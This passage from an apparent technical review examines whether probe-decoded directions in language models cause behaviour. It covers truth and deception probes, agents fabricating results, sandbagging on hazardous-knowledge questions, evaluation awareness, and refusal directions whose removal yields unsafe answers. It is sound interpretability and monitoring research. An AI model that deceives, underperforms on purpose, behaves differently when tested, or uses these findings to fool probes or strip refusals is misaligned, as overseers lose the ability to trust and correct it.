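| True | Low | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| False | High | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| False | Low | 450 | 90 (20%) |

The probe is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. Over all 1,000 statements, the model answers "true" to 74% of those with high scores and 26% of those with low scores, so the score seems to predict the answer well. But the model answers "true" to 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones, whatever their score. If the model's answers depended on the probe's direction, we would expect it to reject true statements with low scores more often than true statements with high scores.

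The test also gives the right ranking in the two-value model from the start of the report, where the output depends on a and the probe relies mainly on b. When the concept's value is fixed, b is uncorrelated with a, and the probe's score, a + 8b, has a correlation with a of 1/√17, or 0.24. A probe that read only a would predict every answer. Decoding accuracy, however, ranks b above a.

But a common cause can also make this test misleading. Suppose a and b share a disturbance with a variance of 0.2, such as ambiguity in the prompt, and their total noise stays the same. Their correlation for a fixed concept is then 0.2/(1 × 0.5) = 0.4. A probe on b would predict the model's errors better than chance, although the model never reads b.

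Splitting a model's answers by true label can sometimes show, without any intervention, that the answers do not depend on information a probe can decode. In Jayabahu's game, two of the reward-trained models gave rivals false answers on 46.5% and 53.5% of trials. These rates were near half because each model gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, not because it deceived them inconsistently. Its answers to rivals therefore cannot have depended on the bit, even though probes trained on both kinds of trial decoded the bit perfectly at the final layer.

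### Separating the model's state from the prompt

A probe may predict a model's behaviour only because both depend on the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested for this with a probe trained to predict when a 70-billion-parameter model would "derail" into an odd response. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes) peaked at 0.866, far above the result with shuffled labels. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never gave these responses reached 0.72 on the same prompts. The second probe therefore achieved about 60% of the first probe's advantage over guessing without access to the model that derailed.

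*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote test prompts to look more like real use and found that the more a probe's realism score rose, the more often models switched from deceptive answers to honest ones or refusals. The pattern appeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus, whose developers do not publish the models' activations. The score must have come from another model, so for these two it can only have measured something about the prompts.

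One remedy is to measure the likely common cause and include it in a regression. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied this method to a model's confidence, over 11,000 trials in which the model received different confidence thresholds for answering factual questions. With the threshold alone, the regression's pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.105. Adding question difficulty raised it to 0.141, adding the model's confidence instead raised it to 0.241, and adding both raised it only to 0.242. Researchers could test a probe score the same way.

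In a stricter design, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) measures how often a probe scores a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same problem. This rules out the problem's difficulty as an explanation for the result, but the wording of the attempts could still explain it, since a failed attempt may contain a visible mistake.

Even a signal that predicts the model's own reports may have no effect on them. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes predicted the confidence a model would state, including at tokens where steering or patching had no effect. Similarly, the difficulty probe in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) beat problem length by 12 percentage points at predicting how robust a reasoning model's answers were, though on only 34 cases. Steering at the one strength reported changed the probe's score but not the length of the model's reasoning.

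When steering changes a model's behaviour, the effect can be the opposite of what the probe's label suggests. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Steering the model's activations in the "correct" direction made it endorse its own answer less strongly.

A probe can also recover information that the model's answer does not reflect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested truth probes on the half of the questions where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. The probes' median AUROC was 0.18 or 0.30 above that of the models' own confidence, depending on how the probes were trained. This is a good result for monitoring, but it also suggests that the models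 did not fully use the information when answering. But the probes had the advantage of training on correct labels, so part of their lead may come from regularities in the questions.

### Finding the components that read a direction

A more direct approach follows the signal to its receivers. In a transformer, these are the later MLP units and attention heads, and their input weights determine how they respond to a direction. If we move the activation a distance δ along a direction u of length 1, the input to an MLP unit with weights w changes by

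δ(w·u)

leaving out the rescaling before each layer. An attention head has three sets of input weights. Two of them, the query and key weights, determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value weights determine what it takes. A direction may therefore affect where a head gets its information without being part of what the head copies.

Almost every later unit responds slightly to any direction, so researchers should look for unusually strong responses. With 4,000 values in the stream and 450,000 later MLP units, the best-aligned unit would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with any given direction by chance, so a unit at 0.3 would stand out but one at 0.05 would not. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because real activations and weights favour some directions over others. Directions that resemble natural activations are a fairer comparison.

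A strongly aligned unit may still not respond, because many MLP units output almost nothing when their input is well below zero. Suppose that w·u is 0.5 and the concept moves the activation by 4 along u, which raises the unit's input by 2. The unit switches on if its input is usually near −1, but stays off if it is usually near −10. Researchers therefore need to run the model on real prompts, change the activation along the direction and record which heads and units respond.

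Researchers can then give the altered activation to one component while every other component gets the original, and see whether the output changes. Ma and Rui came close to this in their work on rhymes, where they patched only what five attention heads carried to the line break. If no single component responds strongly, the model might still use the direction through many weak responses, so researchers should also test groups of components.

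### What produces a probe score

Circuit tracing normally starts from the logit of the next token and works back through the components that raised it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) started from a probe's score instead. To make the tracing possible, they replaced the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features. This method identifies what produces the probe's score, but not which later parts of the model read the probe's direction.

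For each prompt, they traced both the probe score and the next token, then removed features that appeared in only one trace or in both. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
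| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and chooses its output through separable mechanisms. Part of that result follows from how they selected features. They chose the first group because it was absent from the next token's trace, so it isn't surprising that removing these features often didn't change the token. For truthfulness, most of the probe's score depended on features in both traces, and removing those changed the next token in two-thirds of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe didn't change the probe's score. They also tested only the next token, while a concept such as toxicity might affect a later part of the answer.

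The traces are more useful for checking what a probe has learned. One feature appeared in the traces of 71 prompts that required reasoning and in none that required only recall. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the reasoning probe was partly detecting the form of the question. The most informative feature for sentiment responded almost equally to positive and negative prompts. One of the strongest features for truthfulness responded to place names, which were common in the dataset's false statements. A high accuracy score would not reveal these possible confounds.

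### Predicting activations from concepts

A decoding probe shows that a concept is present but not how much of the activation it accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with an "encoding probe", a linear regression that predicts the activation from several concepts at once. They measure the share of the activations' variance that the regression fails to explain, then remove one concept and fit it again. The contribution of that concept is

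unexplained variance without the concept − unexplained variance with all concepts

Like conditional probing, this method accounts for overlap between concepts, but it can handle several at once. In BERT and two speech models, removing grammatical features from the regression raised the unexplained variance even though information about the words remained. The activations therefore encoded something about grammar beyond the words themselves.

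The results from the two kinds of probe differed most clearly in a speech model trained to identify speakers. A decoding probe could recover speech sounds from the model's top layers more accurately than by guessing the most common sound. But speech sounds made up only a tiny part of the activations in those layers. Removing them from the encoding probe's inputs hardly increased the unexplained variance, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

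That makes them less likely to be used, but Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and can't establish a concept's role in the computation. Later layers can amplify a small signal or leave a large one unused. In the two-value model, the concept accounts for 94% of the variance in b, which has no effect on the output, but only 50% of the variance in a, which completely determines the output.

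## Truth and deception: which decoded directions affect the output

Researchers have tried several of these tests on truth and deception, but the results are hard to compare because a probe labelled "deception" might detect the truth of a statement, an instruction to lie, the answer the model is about to give, or an intent to mislead someone.

### Four things a deception probe may read

Suppose a model judges statements as true or false and always obeys its instructions.

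| Statement | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Be honest | True |
| Paris is in France | Lie | False |
| Paris is in Germany | Be honest | False |
| Paris is in Germany | Lie | True |

If every training prompt asks for honesty, a probe can't distinguish the truth of a statement from the model's answer, because the two always match. The same problem arises if every prompt asks for a lie, because the two are always opposite and a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. Using both kinds of prompt separates truth from the answer. But "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" still go together in every example, and separating them requires examples in which the model doesn't follow the instruction.

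The table leaves out intent. A model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one misleads nobody, but a model that hides a failed task may mislead the user without being told to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because they can't confidently label cases as deceptive or honest. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the goal behind a deceptive answer may come from training, the prompt or the software around the model. An experiment could therefore find a mechanism that produces deceptive answers without showing that the model has a deceptive goal of its own.

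### Early evidence that truth directions can change answers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They then steered LLaMA-2 models along the probe directions while the models labelled Spanish–English translations TRUE or FALSE. Each push was just large enough to give the average false statement the probe score of the average true one. They measured its effect as

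(change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)) / (normal gap between true and false statements)

so 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, two probes trained on statements about cities classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects. The logistic-regression direction had an effect of 0.13, while the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had an effect of 0.77. Similarly, in the two-value model, a push along (1, 2) changes the output much more than an equal push along (1, 8).

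This is evidence that a truth direction can be enough to change an answer, but the direction may encode more than truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction by comparing likely and unlikely final words in text that made no factual claims. It classified truth poorly, and on some datasets worse than chance, yet its effect was 0.70. They suggest this is because true translations are also more probable text (correlation 0.95). The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations, so steering on those would have better separated truth from plausibility.

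They did not remove the directions, so the experiment doesn't test necessity. The models were also labelling statements, not lying about them.

### A truth probe on a model told to lie

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. The task, taken from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), is to answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement. At layer 20, on the last token of the prompt, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

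To find out which parts of the activation the model uses, they split it into SAE features. The probe's score is then approximately

score ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where w is the probe's weights, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current prompt. They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature would shift the gap between the "True" and "False" logits.

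The rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 7 of their top 50, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200, an overlap of 11–14%. That is low, but the rankings are clearly related, because chance would produce only 0.02 shared features in the top 16 and 2.4 in the top 200.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed features that ranked high on both lists ("shared"), features that ranked high only for the probe ("probe-only"), or random features. The table shows how many answers changed.

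| Test | Features removed | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 16 | 13.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of five runs | 23 | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Features ranked on half the statements, tested on the rest | 28 | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The abstract reports that removing shared features changed "up to 27%" of answers, compared with 6% and 1% for the other sets. But the 27% came from removing 54 features, while the 6% and 1% match the results for removing 16. The last row gives the fairest comparison, because the test statements played no part in choosing the features, and the gap there is 3.7 percentage points, or about 30 statements in 800. Removing more shared features doesn't always change more answers. The share of answers changed peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features push the answer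 the other way.

The random features are a weak control because few SAE features are active at once, and removing 16 of the 16,384 at random usually removes almost nothing. The 16 features most aligned with the probe are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but changed only about half as many answers as removing the shared features did. The shared features' larger effect therefore doesn't come from removing more of the activation.

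### More lies after removing "truth" features

Removing 16 shared features made the model lie more often when instructed to. Of its answers to 800 statements, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The drop implies that 70 to 74 of the 86 new "False" answers were wrong.

More answers changed from "True" to "False" than the reverse, partly because the model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, leaving only 90 "False" answers to change. The rates also differed, with 12.1% of the "True" answers changing compared with 4.4% of the "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues explain this remaining difference by saying that the shared features carry evidence that a statement is true. But removing features that merely favour the word "True" would have the same effect, and the gradient ranking selects features for their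 influence on that word. Removing the shared features also changed the probe's score by only about 5%, which is surprisingly little if they carry much of the truth signal.

The title *Decodability is Not Causality* also suggests a wider gap between what the probe decodes and what the model uses than the experiments found. Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues chose the 16 features that best reproduced the probe's score on real prompts, without using information about the model's output. Removing those features changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared features did.

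Only 3 of these 16 features were among the 16 most aligned with the probe, because alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds 0.5. The "probe-only" features may therefore contribute little to the score on real prompts. The experiments show that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features that matter to the output, but they don't show that the probe detects information the model doesn't use.

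The study shows that the probe direction can be decoded and is partly necessary for the output, since removing it changes about a fifth of the answers. It doesn't test sufficiency, because Tiwari and colleagues never added the features. They acknowledge that influence on True/False answers doesn't establish a general mechanism for deception, and almost all of the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

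The method depends on two conditions that can easily fail. First, the SAE has to capture the signal the probe uses. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat its tests, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that signal. Second, the probe's weights have to be stable. Tiwari and colleagues set aside a logistic-regression probe with a training accuracy of 98–100% because its most important features changed when they varied a routine training setting. At one setting, almost none of the original top 30 features remained in the top 30.

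### Separating truth from the prescribed answer

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, where the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either the true bit or the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The ally-trained probe that scored 0.006 for truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The formula doesn't show whether the probe was tracking truth or the prescribed answer.

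The probes trained on both kinds of trial recovered the bit perfectly, but they might have read a copy retained from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this by making the model infer the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. For an inferred bit, probe accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect by layer 24, so the probe wasn't just reading a copied token. But the model lied to rivals only about half the time in this version, and reward training never taught a model to play it properly.

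Retraining a probe for every condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to lie and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across the same versions. For one version, both the new probe and the fixed one were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one scored 0.986. Someone who compared only the new probes might have concluded that the wording changed how the model represents truth.

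### Steering and removing the secret bit

Jayabahu also used directions from both kinds of probe at layer 32 to steer a Gemma-2-9B model prompted to lie to rivals. Each push was about 0.7 times the typical length of an activation. The table covers the 504 rival trials on which the true bit was 1.

| Source of the direction | Truthful answers after a push towards 0 | Truthful answers after a push towards 1 |
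|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on ally trials | 81 | 432 |
| Probe trained on both kinds of trial | 185 | 264 |

The direction that decoded the truth better had less influence on the answer. When the true bit was 0, neither push produced any truthful answers.

The steering seems to affect the model's answer more than its representation of the bit. If pushing towards 1 had made the model represent the bit as 1, a model that lies to rivals should have answered 0, but it answered 1 more often. Jayabahu leaves the question open because applying the same push on every trial can't distinguish a general bias towards one answer from the use of a truth signal.

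The ablations don't settle whether the model's answers depend on the decoded bit. Projecting out the direction didn't change the answers of a reward-trained Gemma model, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly afterward. Removing two to eight directions at layer 32 lowered the new probe's score to about 0.6, slightly above the 0.58 that shuffled labels could produce, so some of the information may have survived.

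Patching the whole activation from an ally trial into a rival trial switched at least 95% of answers in the reliably deceptive Gemma and Qwen models. Something at this token therefore controls the answer, but the patch replaces the truth, the role and the prescribed answer together. The game shows that the bit is decodable and that the ally-trained direction is sufficient to shift the answer, but not that either direction is necessary or that the model uses the truth direction as truth.

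### How much a deception probe depends on its instructions

Many deception probes, including those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested, are trained on pairs of instructions. Each pair has one instruction to be honest and one to be deceptive, both followed by the same factual sentence as the model's response. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the sentence.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual sentences, the layer and the choice of token. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on deception tests, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

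The experimenters conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of the response. But the two classes differ only in their prompts, so we would expect the prompt to matter most regardless of whether a probe reads intent, a persona or the wording of the instruction. The percentages also depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor, and they compared only three layers.

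The errors suggest that the usual probe detects something broader than intent to deceive. It flagged fiction as deceptive, along with a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson whose prompt encouraged it to protect the company. On one set of questions that pressured models to lie about facts they knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. With an instruction pair about lying under pressure, the AUROC rose to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose this pair after seeing the results, so 0.697 is an optimistic estimate. When they split each test set in half, the pair that did best on one half also did best on the other half 45% of the time.

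Jayabahu gives a way to check whether a probe could have learned to detect lying itself. With equal numbers of both prompts, the labels "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" agree at a rate of

½[(1 − lying rate when asked for honesty) + lying rate when asked for a lie]

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction label matched the behavior label 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed one pair of instructions, which made the two labels identical. With other wordings Gemma sometimes disobeyed, so Jayabahu could test whether an instruction probe detected the actual lies. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for another, so it didn't track lying consistently.

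Natarajan and colleagues only decoded information from activations, mostly differences between prompts. They did not change any activations, so their results provide no evidence that the decoded directions are necessary or sufficient for the model's output.

### Deception with and without an instruction

Safety researchers worry most about models that deceive without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered questions under prompts that either told it to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. Another model judged whether the answers to the incentive-only prompts were deceptive.

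The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were related. Over the response tokens, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best result the other way was 0.918. Part of this difference is because instructed deception was easier to detect. Probes trained and tested on the same kind scored 1.000 for instructed deception and 0.981 for spontaneous deception.

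Luikham also steered the model with each direction. The judge scored the answers for deception from 0 to 100.

| Prompt and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive only, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Asked for honesty, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Asked for honesty, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

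Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better than spontaneous ones, but when the directions were added, the instructed ones had a clear advantage only for fabrication. The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so the spontaneous fabrication direction came from few examples, and noise may explain its weaker steering.

Subtracting either direction reduced deception, and here the instructed direction also had the larger effect on omission. On prompts that told the model to deceive, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the omission score from 80.2 to 14.3, while the spontaneous direction lowered it only to 40.2. On uninstructed prompts that had produced fabrications, subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of the answers honest, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. The two real directions clearly did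 more than disturb the model, but disturbance alone could account for a good part of the effect.

The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). A direction can therefore strongly affect the output even when the concept is hard to decode at the token it came from. The instructed and spontaneous deception directions at that token were also nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.01 at the layer Luikham used for probing, so the steering results don't show that both kinds of deception work through one shared direction.

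These experiments show that both kinds of deception can be decoded, and that changing the model's activations along the decoded directions is sufficient to change its output. They don't show that the directions are necessary, because subtracting a fixed amount pushes the model towards honesty instead of removing what it had encoded.

A direction that detects lies well can also fail to steer the model. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found a lie direction that transferred between model families with an average AUROC of 0.933. Adding it to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight. This was a small test of whether changing the direction is enough to change the output. The probe may also have detected something other than deception, because many of the lie prompts shared a role-play template.

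### Signals before an agent's lie

An agent may show signs of deception many steps before it reports a false result. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B agents on tasks they couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The prompts contained no instructions to deceive. Some agents admitted the problem, while others guessed or made up a file.

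For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed which way the agent would go, then trained a nonlinear detector on activations from earlier steps. The detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894. When they left out the last seven of those earlier steps, the AUROC was 0.904. Only longer runs have enough earlier steps for this, so the two figures may not cover the same runs.

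When steps were counted from the start of a run, the detectors were close to chance after one step (0.512) and averaged 0.800 after ten, but most fell back to near chance at eleven. A live monitor would have to do this harder version of the task, because the timing of the decisive step isn't known in advance. Li and colleagues don't compare the detector with one that reads only the transcript, so the activations might reflect events that make deception more likely, such as repeated failures, rather than a plan to deceive.

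Li and colleagues also steered the flagged runs towards honesty, using the difference between the average activations of honest and deceptive runs. Of 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56.0%) became honest and 7 became invalid. But of 48 flagged runs that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. They report no comparison with random directions, and they chose the steering strength that worked best on the test runs. The study provides good evidence of decoding and suggestive evidence of sufficiency. They did not test necessity by removing the direction. Because they labelled runs by behaviour, they don't claim to have detected intent.

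## Refusal and evaluation awareness: one strong case and one disputed case

Deception probes are hard to test partly because researchers can't always tell which answers are deceptive. Refusals are much easier to recognise and count, because a chat model faced with a harmful request usually either helps or writes something like "I cannot help with that". Refusal is also the safety behaviour that responds most clearly to adding and removing a direction. Probes can also decode evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, but its connection to behaviour is much less clear.

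### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that affected refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and removing the direction made them refuse far less and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions that they normally followed. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. None of the studies of truth and deception in the previous section showed that the same direction was both necessary and sufficient for a behavior.

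An audit in August 2026 gave a slightly weaker result. It applied SIEVE, a set of checks for safety probes, to harmful and harmless prompts that shared trigger words. The refusal probe had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for a text-only baseline. The auditor chose the best of five layers by AUROC, so 0.97 is slightly inflated. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.02. The refusal direction clearly matters, but about 60% of the refusals remained after its removal.

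The test of sufficiency gave mixed results. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate to 0.98, at least 0.34 higher than adding any control direction did. Subtracting it changed the rate by only 0.18, about as much as subtracting an unrelated direction did (0.17). SIEVE requires a direction to have a larger effect than the controls both when added and when subtracted, so refusal missed the top rating. This requirement seems too strict, because subtracting a direction doesn't test sufficiency.

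### Several directions can control the same refusals

A model can have many directions that are each enough to control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the models it covered. A cone is the set of directions made by adding a few basic directions in any positive amounts, and every direction in the cones it found controls refusal.

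Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, added and removed one, two, three or five directions at a time to see when extra directions stopped helping. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and directions from three different methods worked about equally well. But even five directions didn't reliably control refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent, so damage to the model may explain some of that failure.

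*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every sort, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. However, refusal rates were close to their maximum at the steering strengths reported, so any differences between directions would be hard to see.

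Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Someone who had only added directions might have concluded that all 11 kinds of refusal work the same way.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Models mostly refuse harmful requests, so a refusal direction might represent the harm, the refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two by including harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens, clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

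Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether the request could cause harm and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

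The refusal half of that result is ambiguous, because models also use the word "No" to refuse. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, its authors accepted that the refusal direction may only bring out refusal words rather than represent a decision to decline. Other tests of the harmfulness half have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that a harm direction flipped 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter repeat that included a random direction.

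Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, so a monitor can use the harmfulness signal to catch prompts the model fails to refuse. On jailbreaks that used persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

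Reblitz-Richardson also asked how much of a model's moral information affects refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, a probe distinguished moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage of training. Reblitz-Richardson then patched activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs, using more and more of the directions that carry this content, and compared the effects with those of a full patch.

| Moral directions patched | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
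|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend on a small part of this information, mostly a signal for harm, while moral judgement depends on much more of it. If so, even a perfect probe for moral content would reveal little about what makes the model refuse. But the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement included zero. The effect on refusal was a shift along the refusal direction, not a change in what the model wrote, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding shares were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, so refusal doesn't depend on only a small part of this information in every model.

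### What a probe for evaluation awareness may be reading

The SIEVE audit also tested a probe for whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the auditor removed one tag from the prompt. Removing a random piece of text of the same length made almost no difference. Ablating the probe's direction also did not remove the behaviour.

The auditor concluded that the probe had been tracking the prompt rather than the model's belief. The drop to 0.50 doesn't show this by itself, because the tag was the model's only evidence about whether it was being monitored. Without the tag, the model would have had no basis for a belief, so even a perfect probe for that belief would have fallen to chance. A better test would give the model the same information in different words and check whether the probe still worked.

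Format is a more general confound, since tests often look like exam questions and real users often write casually. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify conversations as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When format and purpose varied separately, Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified almost anything in benchmark format as a test. Nayan and colleagues cite Devbunova (2026), who found that standard probes for evaluation awareness also mostly track format, although training on prompts that separate format from purpose recovers a genuine signal.

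### Steering a model that underperforms on purpose

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained several probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but the researchers chose one with 0.816 because it worked better on other datasets. Classifiers that used only prompt length or special characters scored below 0.6.

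They then told the model to deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each method recovered.

| Intervention | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Steering with linear probes | Under 5% |
| Steering with the best relevant SAE feature | 25% |
| Steering with an SAE feature for Japanese emoticons | 22% |
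| Adding text about deployment to the prompt | 83% |

The SAE results are less impressive than they look. The questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy and recover (25 − 15.6)/(58.6 − 15.6), or 22%, of the lost accuracy. A feature could therefore recover 22% just by disrupting the model's attempt to choose wrong answers, which is probably what the emoticon feature did.

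The added text restored most of the accuracy, but it may have done so by acting as a new instruction rather than by changing whether the model thought it was being tested. The probe result is good evidence that steering along these directions, at the strengths tried, doesn't undo deliberate underperformance. It is weaker evidence that the model's answers don't depend on evaluation awareness, because the model had been told to underperform.

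### Probe scores, stated awareness and steering

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared three measures on six open models. They built a probe from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. They also steered the models along the probe's direction to see whether the ratings changed.

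At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But over 1,000 test prompts, the correlation between its score and the rating of the response never reached 0.19. A low correlation was almost inevitable, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses received a rating of 0. If a share p of responses shows any awareness, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a rank correlation of only about

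√(3p(1 − p))

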